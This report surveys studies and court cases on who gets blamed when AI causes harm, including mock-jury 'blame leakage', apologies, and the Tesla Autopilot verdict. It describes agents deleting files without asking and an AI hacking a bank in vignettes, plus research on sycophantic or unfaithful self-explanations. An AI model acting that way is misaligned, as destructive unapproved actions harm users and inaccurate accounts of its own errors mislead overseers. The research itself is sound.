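An experiment with far more participants also suggests that shaping an AI affects credit more than blame. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who published a blog post after only skimming it. Robin had written the post with a standard language model, with a personalised model trained further on Robin's own writing, or without a language model. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

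The table shows how much higher or lower Robin's rating was with the personalised model than with the standard one.

| Country | Change in credit for a useful post | Change in blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +14.3 | +1.8 |
| United States | +17.6 | −2.7 |
| Singapore | +17.6 | +3.7 |
| China | +5.1 | +5.3 |

In three of the four countries, personalisation clearly raised credit but made no significant difference to blame. In China, the increase in credit could have been chance. Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalised model, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology.

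Participants' comments help explain the difference. Some gave Robin credit because the personalised model drew on Robin's earlier work. When the post was harmful, they objected that Robin had published it without checking properly, and Robin was equally careless with both models. British participants also blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing the post unaided, but this difference was not significant among American and Chinese participants.

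Robin had not personalised the model carelessly, so the experiment does not show that people excuse careless configurers. Blame might well have risen if Robin had trained the model on articles already known to be false. Participants also rated only Robin, so Earp and colleagues could not tell whether personalisation shifted blame away from the model or its developer. They collected the data in mid-2023, when language models were still new to most people.

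### What experts expect of developers

Experts on AI risk also assign developers a large role, though in addressing risks rather than in taking blame after failures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should be responsible for addressing 24 risks, from false information to AI-enabled weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable.

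These ratings concern preventing future harm, but they are still related to blame for harm that has already happened. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as being able and obliged to address a risk, and allowing the harm to happen by failing to act. Obligation and ability are also the Path Model's conditions for blaming someone for unintended harm, so the experts were in effect identifying who would be open to blame if they did nothing.

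The public seems to agree with the experts about developers. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer more than anyone else when the AI had chosen to hack the bank, and most of Shi and colleagues' participants held the company responsible for the fake counsellor. There may be less agreement about governments. In Joo's story about an AI that showed violent videos to a child, participants gave the government less than half as much blame as they gave the programmer. But they were judging one incident, in which a regulator is a remote cause, while the experts were considering whole classes of risk, which a regulator may be well placed to reduce.

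MIT's *Delphi findings*, an online presentation of the experts' ratings, lists deployers separately from developers. Most of the experiments do not make this distinction, but it is still too coarse for Ruth's case. The software company that sold the agent is a deployer, and so, in a sense, is Ruth's firm, which started using it. Tom set the permissions as part of his job, and we can't tell from either category how much blame he should get.

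### The missing configurer

None of these experiments measured blame on a configurer separately from blame on the developer and the user. Dong and Bocian came close with a story about a Tesla owner who had selected the "Assertive" driving mode. But the owner was also the user, so participants' ratings could not separate blame for choosing the setting from blame for using the car.

A study could fill this gap with a version of the deleted-surveys story. All participants would read that the agent had permission to delete files and used it. The story would vary only in who had granted that permission: the developer, the deployer, Tom or Ana. Participants would rate how much each party caused the loss and how much each was to blame, then divide 100% of the blame among them. If people care who made the choice, each party should receive more blame when it granted the permission than when another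 party did. If Ana and the agent received most of the blame in every version, the configurer's choice would have little effect on blame.

The same experiment could test whether configurers escape blame because nobody sees what they did. Half the participants would at first see only Ana's request, the agent's reply and the empty folder. They would rate everyone before and after learning about the settings. The other half would know the settings from the start. If the first group's final ratings still blamed Tom less than the second group's did, their first impression would have lowered the blame he received.

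In a further version, Tom could write an instruction never to delete finished work, which the agent ignores. People might blame him less because he tried to prevent the loss, as they did with drivers in the crash study by Stojilović and colleagues. They might also blame him more, because the instruction shows that he foresaw the danger and could have blocked deletion altogether. Replacing the agent with a temporary worker who has the same access would show whether Tom's blame depends on his having configured a machine.

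The experiment would need larger groups than Carro and Lagnado used. Their participants' blame ratings typically had a standard deviation of about 30 points. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 140 participants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in blame, compared with about 80 in their developer study.

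## Does blame shift when the AI explains itself, apologises or accuses someone else?

When Ana finds the empty folder, she will probably ask the agent what happened, and its answer could affect whom she blames. The answer might reveal a cause she could not see, such as the confirmation step that the deployer left switched off. A fluent apology might make the agent seem more like a person, and people tend to blame an AI somewhat more when they see a mind in it. The agent might also accuse someone else, possibly Ana herself.

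Researchers have mostly tested these effects with robots and simple decision programs. Explanations have usually had little effect on blame unless they revealed that the decision was unfair. Apologies and accusations affect how much people like and trust a machine, which is not the same as whom they blame.

### Explanations

When a machine behaves oddly and nobody knows why, people may blame each other. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) describes observations of a hospital delivery robot. When the robot did something nurses couldn't explain, they blamed co-workers for disturbing it.

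In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) used observations of a hospital delivery robot to design an experiment that varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and blame, as described earlier, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot any less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

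Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found no such effect in three vignette studies with 1,153 people in the United States. In the first, a firm's AI rejected a job applicant called Taylor. The AI gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or stated that it had rejected her because she was a woman. In the other two, a hospital's AI classed Taylor as a non-critical patient, and she later either received medication or died. Participants rated how much they blamed the AI, its developer and the firm or hospital. (Lima and colleagues call the firm and the hospital "users", although they were closer to deployers.)

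The table summarises the results across the three studies.

| Change in the story | Blame on AI | Blame on developer | Blame on firm or hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gave an ordinary reason | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| AI gave a discriminatory reason | No clear change | Largest increase | Smaller increase |
| Decision caused more harm | Smaller increase | Smaller increase | Largest increase |

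Participants given the ordinary reason learned why the AI had turned Taylor down, but not who had made it work that way. In the hospital with the delivery robot, an explanation could have cleared the co-workers whom the nurses suspected. This difference may be why Kim and Hinds found an effect and Lima and colleagues did not, although their experiments differed in many other ways.

The discriminatory reason did give participants new evidence that the developer had built an unfair system. They learned of the discrimination only because the AI reported it. Lima and colleagues worry that developers could design explanations to hide such facts. If the AI had rejected Taylor for being a woman but cited her experience as the reason, participants would presumably have blamed the developer no more than if the system had been fair.

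Surprisingly, an openly sexist decision did not increase blame on the AI, perhaps because people may think a machine cannot be prejudiced. Blame on the AI depended much more on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Participants who thought it did blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the developer and the firm or hospital, while those who rejected the idea gave it almost no blame. The analysis explained about 44% of the variation in blame on the AI when it included the reasons participants wrote down, compared with 3% without them. But this partly measures the same opinion twice, because "the system is to blame" counted as a reason for blaming the system.

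An explanation could also affect how much users blame themselves. Under the Path Model, they should blame themselves more if the explanation gave them a chance to notice the mistake. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Mara and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a mushroom identification app. In the first study, 410 people looked at 15 photographs and decided which mushrooms were safe to eat. For about half of the participants, the app also highlighted the parts of each picture that had most influenced its answer and displayed similar mushrooms for comparison. Everyone then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and poisoned a friend.

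Participants who had seen explanations blamed the AI slightly less (3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.2). They also blamed themselves slightly more (5.5 compared with 5.3), but this could be due to chance. A second study, with 501 people, tested three kinds of explanation separately. Blame on the AI was only 0.1 or 0.2 points lower with each, which could also be due to chance. People who thought they could have spotted the mistake blamed themselves more, as the Path Model predicts, but the explanations did not reliably increase self-blame.

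The explanations covered the mushrooms in the photographs but not the one that poisoned the friend. An explanation of the fatal mistake might have had a larger effect, especially if it contained an obvious warning sign the user had ignored.

### Apologies

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot. The chatbot had made one of three mistakes with a user called Alice. It suggested nursing or teaching when she asked about careers, cited an article that did not exist, or got the time of a booking wrong. A rote apology consisted of "I'm sorry" and a correction. An explanatory apology added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one added its effect on Alice.

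Participants generally preferred the explanatory apology and liked the rote one least. For the career advice, though, they preferred the empathic apology. The explanatory one attributed the advice to stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, which some participants took as an excuse. Across all the stories, about 12% of those who rejected an explanatory apology objected that it made excuses or shifted the blame. For the invented reference, participants had no clear favourite.

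Most participants did not think a chatbot could be responsible for much. On average, they rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for their own actions at 2.5 out of 7. When they explained their ratings, 39% described chatbots as code that does only what it is programmed to do, and 30% as machines without consciousness. Another 31% pointed to the people behind the AI.

Ashktorab and colleagues report that participants distinguished between the code, the programmers and the company. However, their published categories group the people who make chatbots with the people who use them, so we cannot tell how many participants held programmers responsible rather than the company. Participants' comments on each mistake are a little more specific. About 12% attributed the biased career advice to how the chatbot was programmed, and the same share attributed the wrong booking time to the user.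 Only 4% faulted the user for the invented reference.

These results show which apologies people like, but not whether an apology changes blame, because every version of the story included an apology and participants did not rate each party's blame before and after reading it. An apology could make people more forgiving of the chatbot, or it could convince them that the chatbot was at fault.

It also matters who apologises. Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who holds that a full apology comes from the party responsible for the wrong and includes a commitment not to repeat it. If Ruth's agent apologised for the lost surveys, she would still lack a full apology, because the agent could not commit the deployer to switching on the confirmation step.

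### Accusing the user

A machine can also blame the person it works with. In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (Groom, Chen and colleagues, 2010), participants taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot performed badly and then blamed the participant, the team or itself. Participants reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them and preferred the one that blamed itself to the other two.

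Their dislike might have been reasonable if the accusation was false. *I think you are doing a bad job!* (van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021) therefore varied whether the robot blamed the right player. Sixty young people on a university campus each played a counting game with Pepper, a humanoid robot whose speech the experimenter secretly controlled. Each pair learned that it had come sixth, and a screen showed which of the two had done worse. Pepper then said either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job".

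Participants rated the robot friendlier and more trustworthy when it blamed itself, and they were more willing to work with it again. Whether the robot was right made no reliable difference to these ratings. If anything, participants found it friendliest when it wrongly blamed itself, although this could be chance. Almost everyone it accused was indignant, including those who had done worse.

Each group had only 15 people, and little was at stake beyond a gift card. Van der Hoorn and colleagues did not ask participants whom they blamed for the result, which matters because someone can resent an accusation and still accept that it is true. But their results suggest that people may like a false confession at least as much as an honest one. Ana might well prefer an agent that took all the blame for the deletion, even if she had worded her request carelessly.

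### Can a language model explain its own mistake?

The robots in these experiments followed a script, so the researchers knew whether their statements were true. A language model generates an apology or explanation the way it generates any other text, and it can be wrong about the cause. It may also lack relevant facts. Ruth's agent can draw on Ana's request and the commands it ran, but it may have no information about who granted its permissions or about an option that the deployer left switched off. Its account would then probably describe a vague request and a hasty deletion, and leave out Tom and the deployer. The confessions that agents have written after real incidents may be wrong or incomplete for the same reasons.

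An AI model can apologise without changing its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 language models with scripted objections, from mild doubt to "That's completely false". The models apologised in 33% of their 32,340 replies, but in 59% of those apologies they kept their original claim.

Ashktorab and colleagues write that chatbots take responsibility for anything that displeases a user, without pushing back. This seems to describe their tone better than their answers. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, models that were challenged apologised to, praised or sided with the user in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. The models varied widely, with GPT-5.2 abandoning its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. The study did not judge whether the models should have given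 way.

Some models are more likely than others to agree with a user who is wrong. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to be warmer. When users stated a false belief, the warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. The gap was 12 points when users also expressed emotion. A user who has just lost four years of work is likely to be emotional and may be wrong about what caused the loss.

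These tests used questions with factual answers, so they are only indirect evidence about fault. They suggest that a model might accept blame for a user's mistake. The same tendency could also lead it to blame the user. If Ana began by apologising for her vague request, the agent might agree that the request was the problem. It might also agree with Tom if he asked whether Ana had been careless. Each of them would then have a written explanation that supported what they already believed.

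### Confident self-criticism

Recent models readily criticise themselves, but this does not mean they are reliable. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match short answers about happiness to the three students who wrote them, aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, and several models usually assigned it to one of the adults. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the writers' ages and asked the model to explain its choices. Only four explanations blamed the text or the set-up, although in some sessions the model had made no mistake.

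DeepSeek V4 mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. Yet when given the answers without any background information, it matched 23% of them correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, and reported an average confidence of 88%. No other model had lower accuracy or higher average confidence.

Lee concludes that a model's skill at diagnosing its errors does not track the quality of its judgements. The results are a good reason not to treat a convincing confession as a sign that the model will do better next time, but they do not show that the confession was false. Treating formal writing as a sign of age is a kind of stereotype, so the diagnosis could have been correct, and a person can also describe a bad habit accurately without giving it up. Each session was separate, so the model had no chance to apply its diagnosis. Lee also used only three pieces of writing and identified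 the explanations by searching for words such as "stereotype".

Other evidence suggests that models' explanations contain some real information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helped other models predict its choice when details of the case changed. The explanations helped for every model tested, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some were still badly misleading. One model explained its choice in a driving dilemma, but contradicted that explanation by choosing to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

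Investigators could use this method after a failure. Suppose Ruth's agent said it had deleted the surveys because Ana wrote "clear out" instead of "archive". Its command log could confirm what it deleted, but not why. The investigators could restore a test folder, run the agent many times with each wording, and see whether the deletions stopped when the instruction said "archive". If the agent still deleted finished surveys, Ana's choice of words would be a poor explanation. Repeating the test with the confirmation step switched on would show how much the deletions depended on a setting the agent hadn't mentioned.

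## Where does the machine's share of blame go when only people can be held liable?

A juror who thinks an AI system deserves 40% of the blame for an accident cannot record that on a verdict form. American courts accept only people and organisations as parties, so the jury must divide all of the fault among them. A defendant who is assigned the machine's share pays more, while a victim who is assigned it recovers less.

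Real verdicts can't show where the AI's share of blame goes, because the AI is never listed on the verdict form. Nguyen and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, first with the AI on the form and then without it. They call it "blame leakage" when blame moves from the AI to the user or the victim rather than to the deployer.

### Four accidents, judged three times

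Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, and the victim lost $100,000 in each. The data-loss story resembles Ruth's case. In it, the owner of an online electronics shop shared a server with a neighbour who ran a restaurant. The shop owner managed the server and ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The neighbour gave an AI system the password and asked it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server held someone else's files. The AI found the server full, assumed old order data was irrelevant and deleted it without asking.

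In the other stories, a scammer used a fan's fake recordings of an influencer to stage a kidnapping, a man with a kidney condition was hospitalised after following a friend's weight-loss advice, and an AI system memorised an unpublished novel and reproduced it for strangers. In every story, one company both developed and deployed the AI, so the results do not distinguish blame for developers from blame for deployers.

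Before they began, participants learned a simplified legal test of fault. A party was at fault if a careful person would have acted differently, the harm would not otherwise have happened, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. In the first phase, they answered yes-or-no questions about the victim, the deployer and the user, then divided 100% of the fault among those three and the AI. In the second phase, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In the third phase, they learned how the law turns percentages into money and divided the fault once more.

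All the participants had university degrees and had passed a comprehension test, so they were better prepared than many real jurors. They also worked alone, whereas jurors deliberate together before reaching a verdict.

### Who blamed the AI

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI in 25% of individual verdicts (one participant's judgement of one story). The share was about 40% for the leaked novel and 37% for the lost data, but only 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. Nothing in the last two stories showed that the AI's output had caused the harm.

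The legal training may have discouraged some people from blaming the AI, but including the AI on the form may have encouraged others to blame it. Participants who saw more mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the one in the story. This was a weaker test of mind perception than Joo's, because participants were not asked how much mind they saw in the AI they were judging.

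Participants disagreed about how separate the AI was from the company behind it. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data and did not blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to". Someone who thinks like the first participant has no obvious reason to transfer the AI's share of blame to the company.

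### A test of the Path Model

Nguyen and colleagues took the yes-or-no questions from the Path Model and used the answers to rank the parties. A party that had not caused the harm ranked lowest, and one that had caused it intentionally ranked highest. Parties that had caused it unintentionally fell in between. They ranked higher if they had either an obligation or the capacity to prevent the harm, and higher still if they had both.

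In the second phase, when two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally but one ranked higher, participants gave the higher-ranked one at least as much fault as the other 84% of the time. Shuffling the shares at random would have produced this 58% of the time. But when two parties had the same answers to every question, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance.

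The model therefore predicts who gets more fault much better than it predicts how much. A yes-or-no answer does not record how easy the harm was to prevent. In the data-loss story, the deployer could have made the AI ask before deleting, and the restaurant owner could have mentioned his neighbour's files. Neither had a specific obligation, so the model ranked them equally, but a juror might reasonably think one precaution more obvious than the other. The 84% may also overstate the model's accuracy, because participants had answered the questions shortly before dividing the fault and may have tried to be consistent.

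### Two measures of blame leakage

Three participants each initially assigned 10% of the blame for the leaked novel to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then disagreed about what to do with the AI's 15%.

The absolute measure of leakage assumes that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's share, which would make the division 10, 55 and 35. Anything extra that goes to the victim or the user counts as leakage. The proportional measure removes the AI and scales up the other shares to total 100. Dividing each by 0.85 gives about 12, 47 and 41, and only increases beyond those figures count as leakage.

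| Second answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10 | 55 | 35 | None | None |
| Second juror | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 points (victim 2, user 6) | None |
| Third juror | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 points (victim 15, user 10) | 17 points (victim 13, user 4) |

The first juror gave everything to the deployer. The second, who wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", kept the three parties' shares in the same proportions as before. The third cut the deployer's share from 40% to 30% even though there was now more fault to assign.

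Nguyen and colleagues could analyse 97 verdicts in which participants had blamed the AI. On the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. The proportional measure excludes two verdicts in which the AI had received all the fault, because the other parties had no shares to scale up. On this measure, blame leaked in 26 of the remaining 95 (27%): to the user alone in 13, to the victim alone in 10 and to both in 3. Both counts ignore changes of up to one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever is larger.

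The gap between 73% and 27% comes mainly from people like the second juror, who did not judge the victim and the user any more harshly relative to the deployer. The victim's and the user's shares rose because the machine was removed from the list, just as Tom's share fell in the earlier example when the deployer was added. The 27% is therefore the better estimate of how often people came to judge the user or the victim more harshly.

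The reason for the change, though, doesn't affect how much the victim collects. Suppose the law reduces compensation by the victim's own share of the fault, each defendant pays only for its own share, and the user has no money. The victim would collect $55,000 under the first juror's division, $47,000 under the second's and $30,000 under the third's.

Leakage was also less common overall than these percentages suggest, because most verdicts gave the AI no blame that could leak. Among all verdicts that passed the attention check, it occurred in about 18% on the absolute measure and 7% on the proportional one. The 27% also leaves out people who shifted blame toward the deployer, such as the first juror, who gave the deployer 8 points more than scaling would have. It is therefore not an average shift against users and victims.

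The experiment had no control group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the form, so it is unclear how much of the change came from removing the AI. Some participants may have changed their minds because they had thought about the case for longer.

### Rules that change a payment abruptly

A small shift in fault can matter a great deal where the law sets a threshold. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault recovers nothing. A common variation denies compensation only to victims with at least half the fault. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them, even one with 1% of the fault. Some states apply this rule only to a defendant with at least 51%.

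Jurors who know these rules might adjust their findings to get the victim paid. In the third phase, a third of participants learned only rules under which payments change gradually, while the others learned one of the four abrupt rules. A calculator showed everyone what their percentages meant in dollars.

None of the four rules alone produced a statistically significant shift towards the victim. Together, they raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant. Only 10 of the 258 verdicts given under an abrupt rule crossed its threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour.

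The few participants who moved a share of blame across a threshold did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the right to compensation, and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51% after assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript was safe, a detail that was not in the story.

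The experiment tested some rules better than others. Most participants who learned about joint and several liability had previously found the deployer blameless, so they could have invented a little fault, but only two did. The test of contributory negligence was much weaker, because few participants had given the victim the small share of blame that a sympathetic juror would be tempted to erase. Participants also saw their earlier answers each time, which probably discouraged changes, and no real victim's compensation depended on their decisions.

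Evidence from real courts is less reassuring. Best and Donohue (2012), whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim in states where doing so would bar the victim from compensation. Those states may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rule changed the juries' findings.

### When the user is a doctor

The users in these stories were ordinary people. A doctor who uses AI also has professional duties, and mock jurors may expect the doctor to catch the machine's mistakes.

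In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more leniently than one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, participants showed no similar leniency toward a doctor who rejected the advice, even though the patient then received standard care.

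A doctor who follows advice to give standard care does what both the machine and the profession recommend, so participants had two reasons to be lenient. When the advice is unusual, the doctor has to choose between following it and giving standard care. Rejecting such advice did not protect doctors, which suggests that people gave the machine's recommendation some weight of its own.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had spotted the problem. But when the AI had missed it too, they were not significantly more lenient than when the radiologist had worked without AI. They tended to judge the radiologist less harshly when told how often the AI made mistakes.

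Disagreeing with the AI could thus hurt the radiologist, but agreeing with it helped little. Neither experiment could reveal blame leakage, because participants judged only the doctor and could not blame the hospital or the company that made the AI. A version of the radiology case that let participants judge all three would show whether people blame the company for the AI's error even when that error does not reduce the doctor's blame.

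### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

A Florida jury divided fault for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

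In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so he will not pay the rest. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total.

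That division included no separate share for Autopilot, and nobody knows how much the jurors would have given it. They may have been thinking mainly about Tesla's own decisions. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the victims mainly argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to make sure they paid attention, and had chosen a name that exaggerated what it could do. In this report's terms, these were complaints about a developer's defaults and permissions.

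McGee still got 67% of the responsibility, twice the company's share, as one might expect from Avery's crash reports. But Avery's participants usually read that the car had told the driver to take over, whereas McGee's car gave no warning. McGee had also taken his eyes off the road, so the 67% is not evidence that he was treated unfairly.

If McGee had sued, his 67% share of the fault would have barred him from recovering anything in most states, according to Marquette University Law School. It also points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. The victims here were bystanders, so McGee's carelessness did not cancel their claim.

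Tesla argued that McGee deserved sole blame, but Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking that court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, a cap of about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

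### Where the law now puts the machine's share

Lawmakers and judges have begun to decide this question directly, and they have reached different answers.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products released from 9 December 2026. The victim must show that the product was defective, but not that the company was negligent. Nguyen and colleagues note that when several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. The machine's share of blame therefore falls on the businesses that made or supplied it. Ruth's firm could not use the directive even if it were in Europe, because the directive compensates only individuals and does not cover data used for professional purposes.

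A Colorado law passed in May 2026, which takes effect in January 2027, divides fault between the developers and deployers of automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. If someone sues for discrimination under state law, each is liable according to its relative fault. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* explains that a developer is liable only when the deployer used the system as the developer had intended, documented, marketed or agreed by contract. The law adds no new joint and several liability, so a victim may not recover full damages if one of the two cannot pay.

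Under the Colorado rule, a court would have to decide whether a discriminatory result came from the developer's model or the deployer's use of it, so configuration would be central to the case. A developer has a good reason to document intended uses narrowly, and a deployer that chooses unusual settings may end up with all the liability. The two cannot simply agree in advance to divide liability differently, because the law voids contract terms that protect a party from liability for its own discriminatory acts, according to Mondaq's *Colorado replaces landmark AI Act*.

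A regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for its AI-generated summaries as the company's own statements, leaving no separate share of blame for the machine. The summaries, called AI Overviews, appear above Google's search results and had falsely linked two publishers to scams and questionable business practices. The court granted an interim injunction against Google on 28 May 2026. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the legal theory unusual.

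German law had long protected search engines from liability for the pages they list. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons for not extending this protection to AI Overviews. The summaries were newly worded, they included claims that appeared in none of the sources, and the people they harmed would otherwise have had no legal remedy. Google had argued that users could check the facts. If the court had accepted this, part of the blame for the machine's error would have shifted to the reader for failing to check, much like blame leakage to a user.

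The ruling concerned an order to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, so the court did not have to divide damages among several parties. The ruling may also not be final, since *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm* (2026) describes a narrower step by California. Since January 2026, state law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm. The law does not settle who takes the machine's share of the blame, since a company can still argue that the user or the victim was careless.

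### The case for making deployers absorb it all

The simplest argument is that an AI system is like an employee. When an employee carelessly injures someone at work, the law adds the employee's share of the fault to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's threshold for joint and several liability.

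Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that if a company could avoid liability for an employee's mistakes by replacing the employee with an AI agent, it would have a financial reason to do so even when the agent made more mistakes. Schneier applies this argument to writers, lawyers and doctors, and concludes that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. After its chatbot promised a customer a discount, Air Canada unsuccessfully argued the opposite, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

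Another argument rests on treating the AI as a product. A company can insure against accidents and spread the cost over all its customers, while an accident may ruin a single victim. Justice Traynor of the Supreme Court of California gave this reason for strict product liability in 1944, in a case about a Coca-Cola bottle. Companies that pay for their systems' errors also have more reason to prevent them.

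Full absorption would not change the user's or the victim's own share of the blame. The restaurant owner would still answer for failing to mention his neighbour's files, and the shop owner would still lose compensation for ignoring the advice about backups, so neither would have less reason to be careful.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for deployers and users who were careless with generative AI, though they don't commit to full absorption. A victim could then collect everything owed from whichever of them had money. With the third juror's division, the victim could claim $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000. This is still $15,000 less than with the first juror's division, because the proposal doesn't address blame that has shifted to the victim.

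### Objections

In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups warn that verdicts like the one against Tesla turn manufacturers into insurers for every injury connected with their products. The groups argue that McGee overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. In their view, the jury penalised Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others, such as cameras to watch the driver. If that becomes the rule, they argue, companies may leave out new features that would save lives.

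This objection has some force when a careful company has to pay for a reckless user. It is weaker when the company pays only for the machine's share, because the user's share is separate. Tesla owed compensatory damages for the 33% of fault that the jury assigned to it, and McGee remained responsible for his 67%. Most of the $243 million was punitive damages, which would raise the same worry under any rule for dividing fault. The groups that filed the brief represent businesses and insurers with money at stake, but their prediction could still be right.

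The objection applies more strongly to joint and several liability. A deployer with 20% of the fault could have to pay $90,000 of a $100,000 loss if the user bore 70% of the fault and had no money. A large company might manage this, but Nguyen and colleagues accept that the cost could slow small ones. They think the stronger incentive to prevent and insure against harm would justify that cost, but their experiment did not test whether it would.

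It is also unclear whether leaked blame is always misplaced. A participant might first fault the AI for deleting files without asking, then decide on reflection that the user should have supervised it. The absolute measure counts this as leakage even if the second judgement is better. The experiment shows that how much money the victim receives can depend on whether the form lists the AI, but calling a particular division wrong requires a further argument about who ought to bear the loss.

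Who should bear the machine's share of blame also depends on who deployed it. The employee comparison works well when a company uses AI to serve the public, as Air Canada did with its chatbot, and the product comparison supports the same answer there. The two comparisons support opposite answers for Ruth, whose agent worked for her own firm on instructions from her own staff. If the law treated the agent as her employee, its share of the blame would go to the firm that lost the files. If the law treated it as a faulty product, the share would go to the software company that sold it or the developer that trained the model.

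Nguyen and colleagues leave developers and deployers to divide liability by contract, reasoning that both are likely to be companies that can negotiate. But a small software company that builds on a large developer's model may have to accept whatever terms it is offered. It could then end up paying for errors in a model it can neither inspect nor retrain.

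## Whom did the parties blame in recent failures of AI agents?

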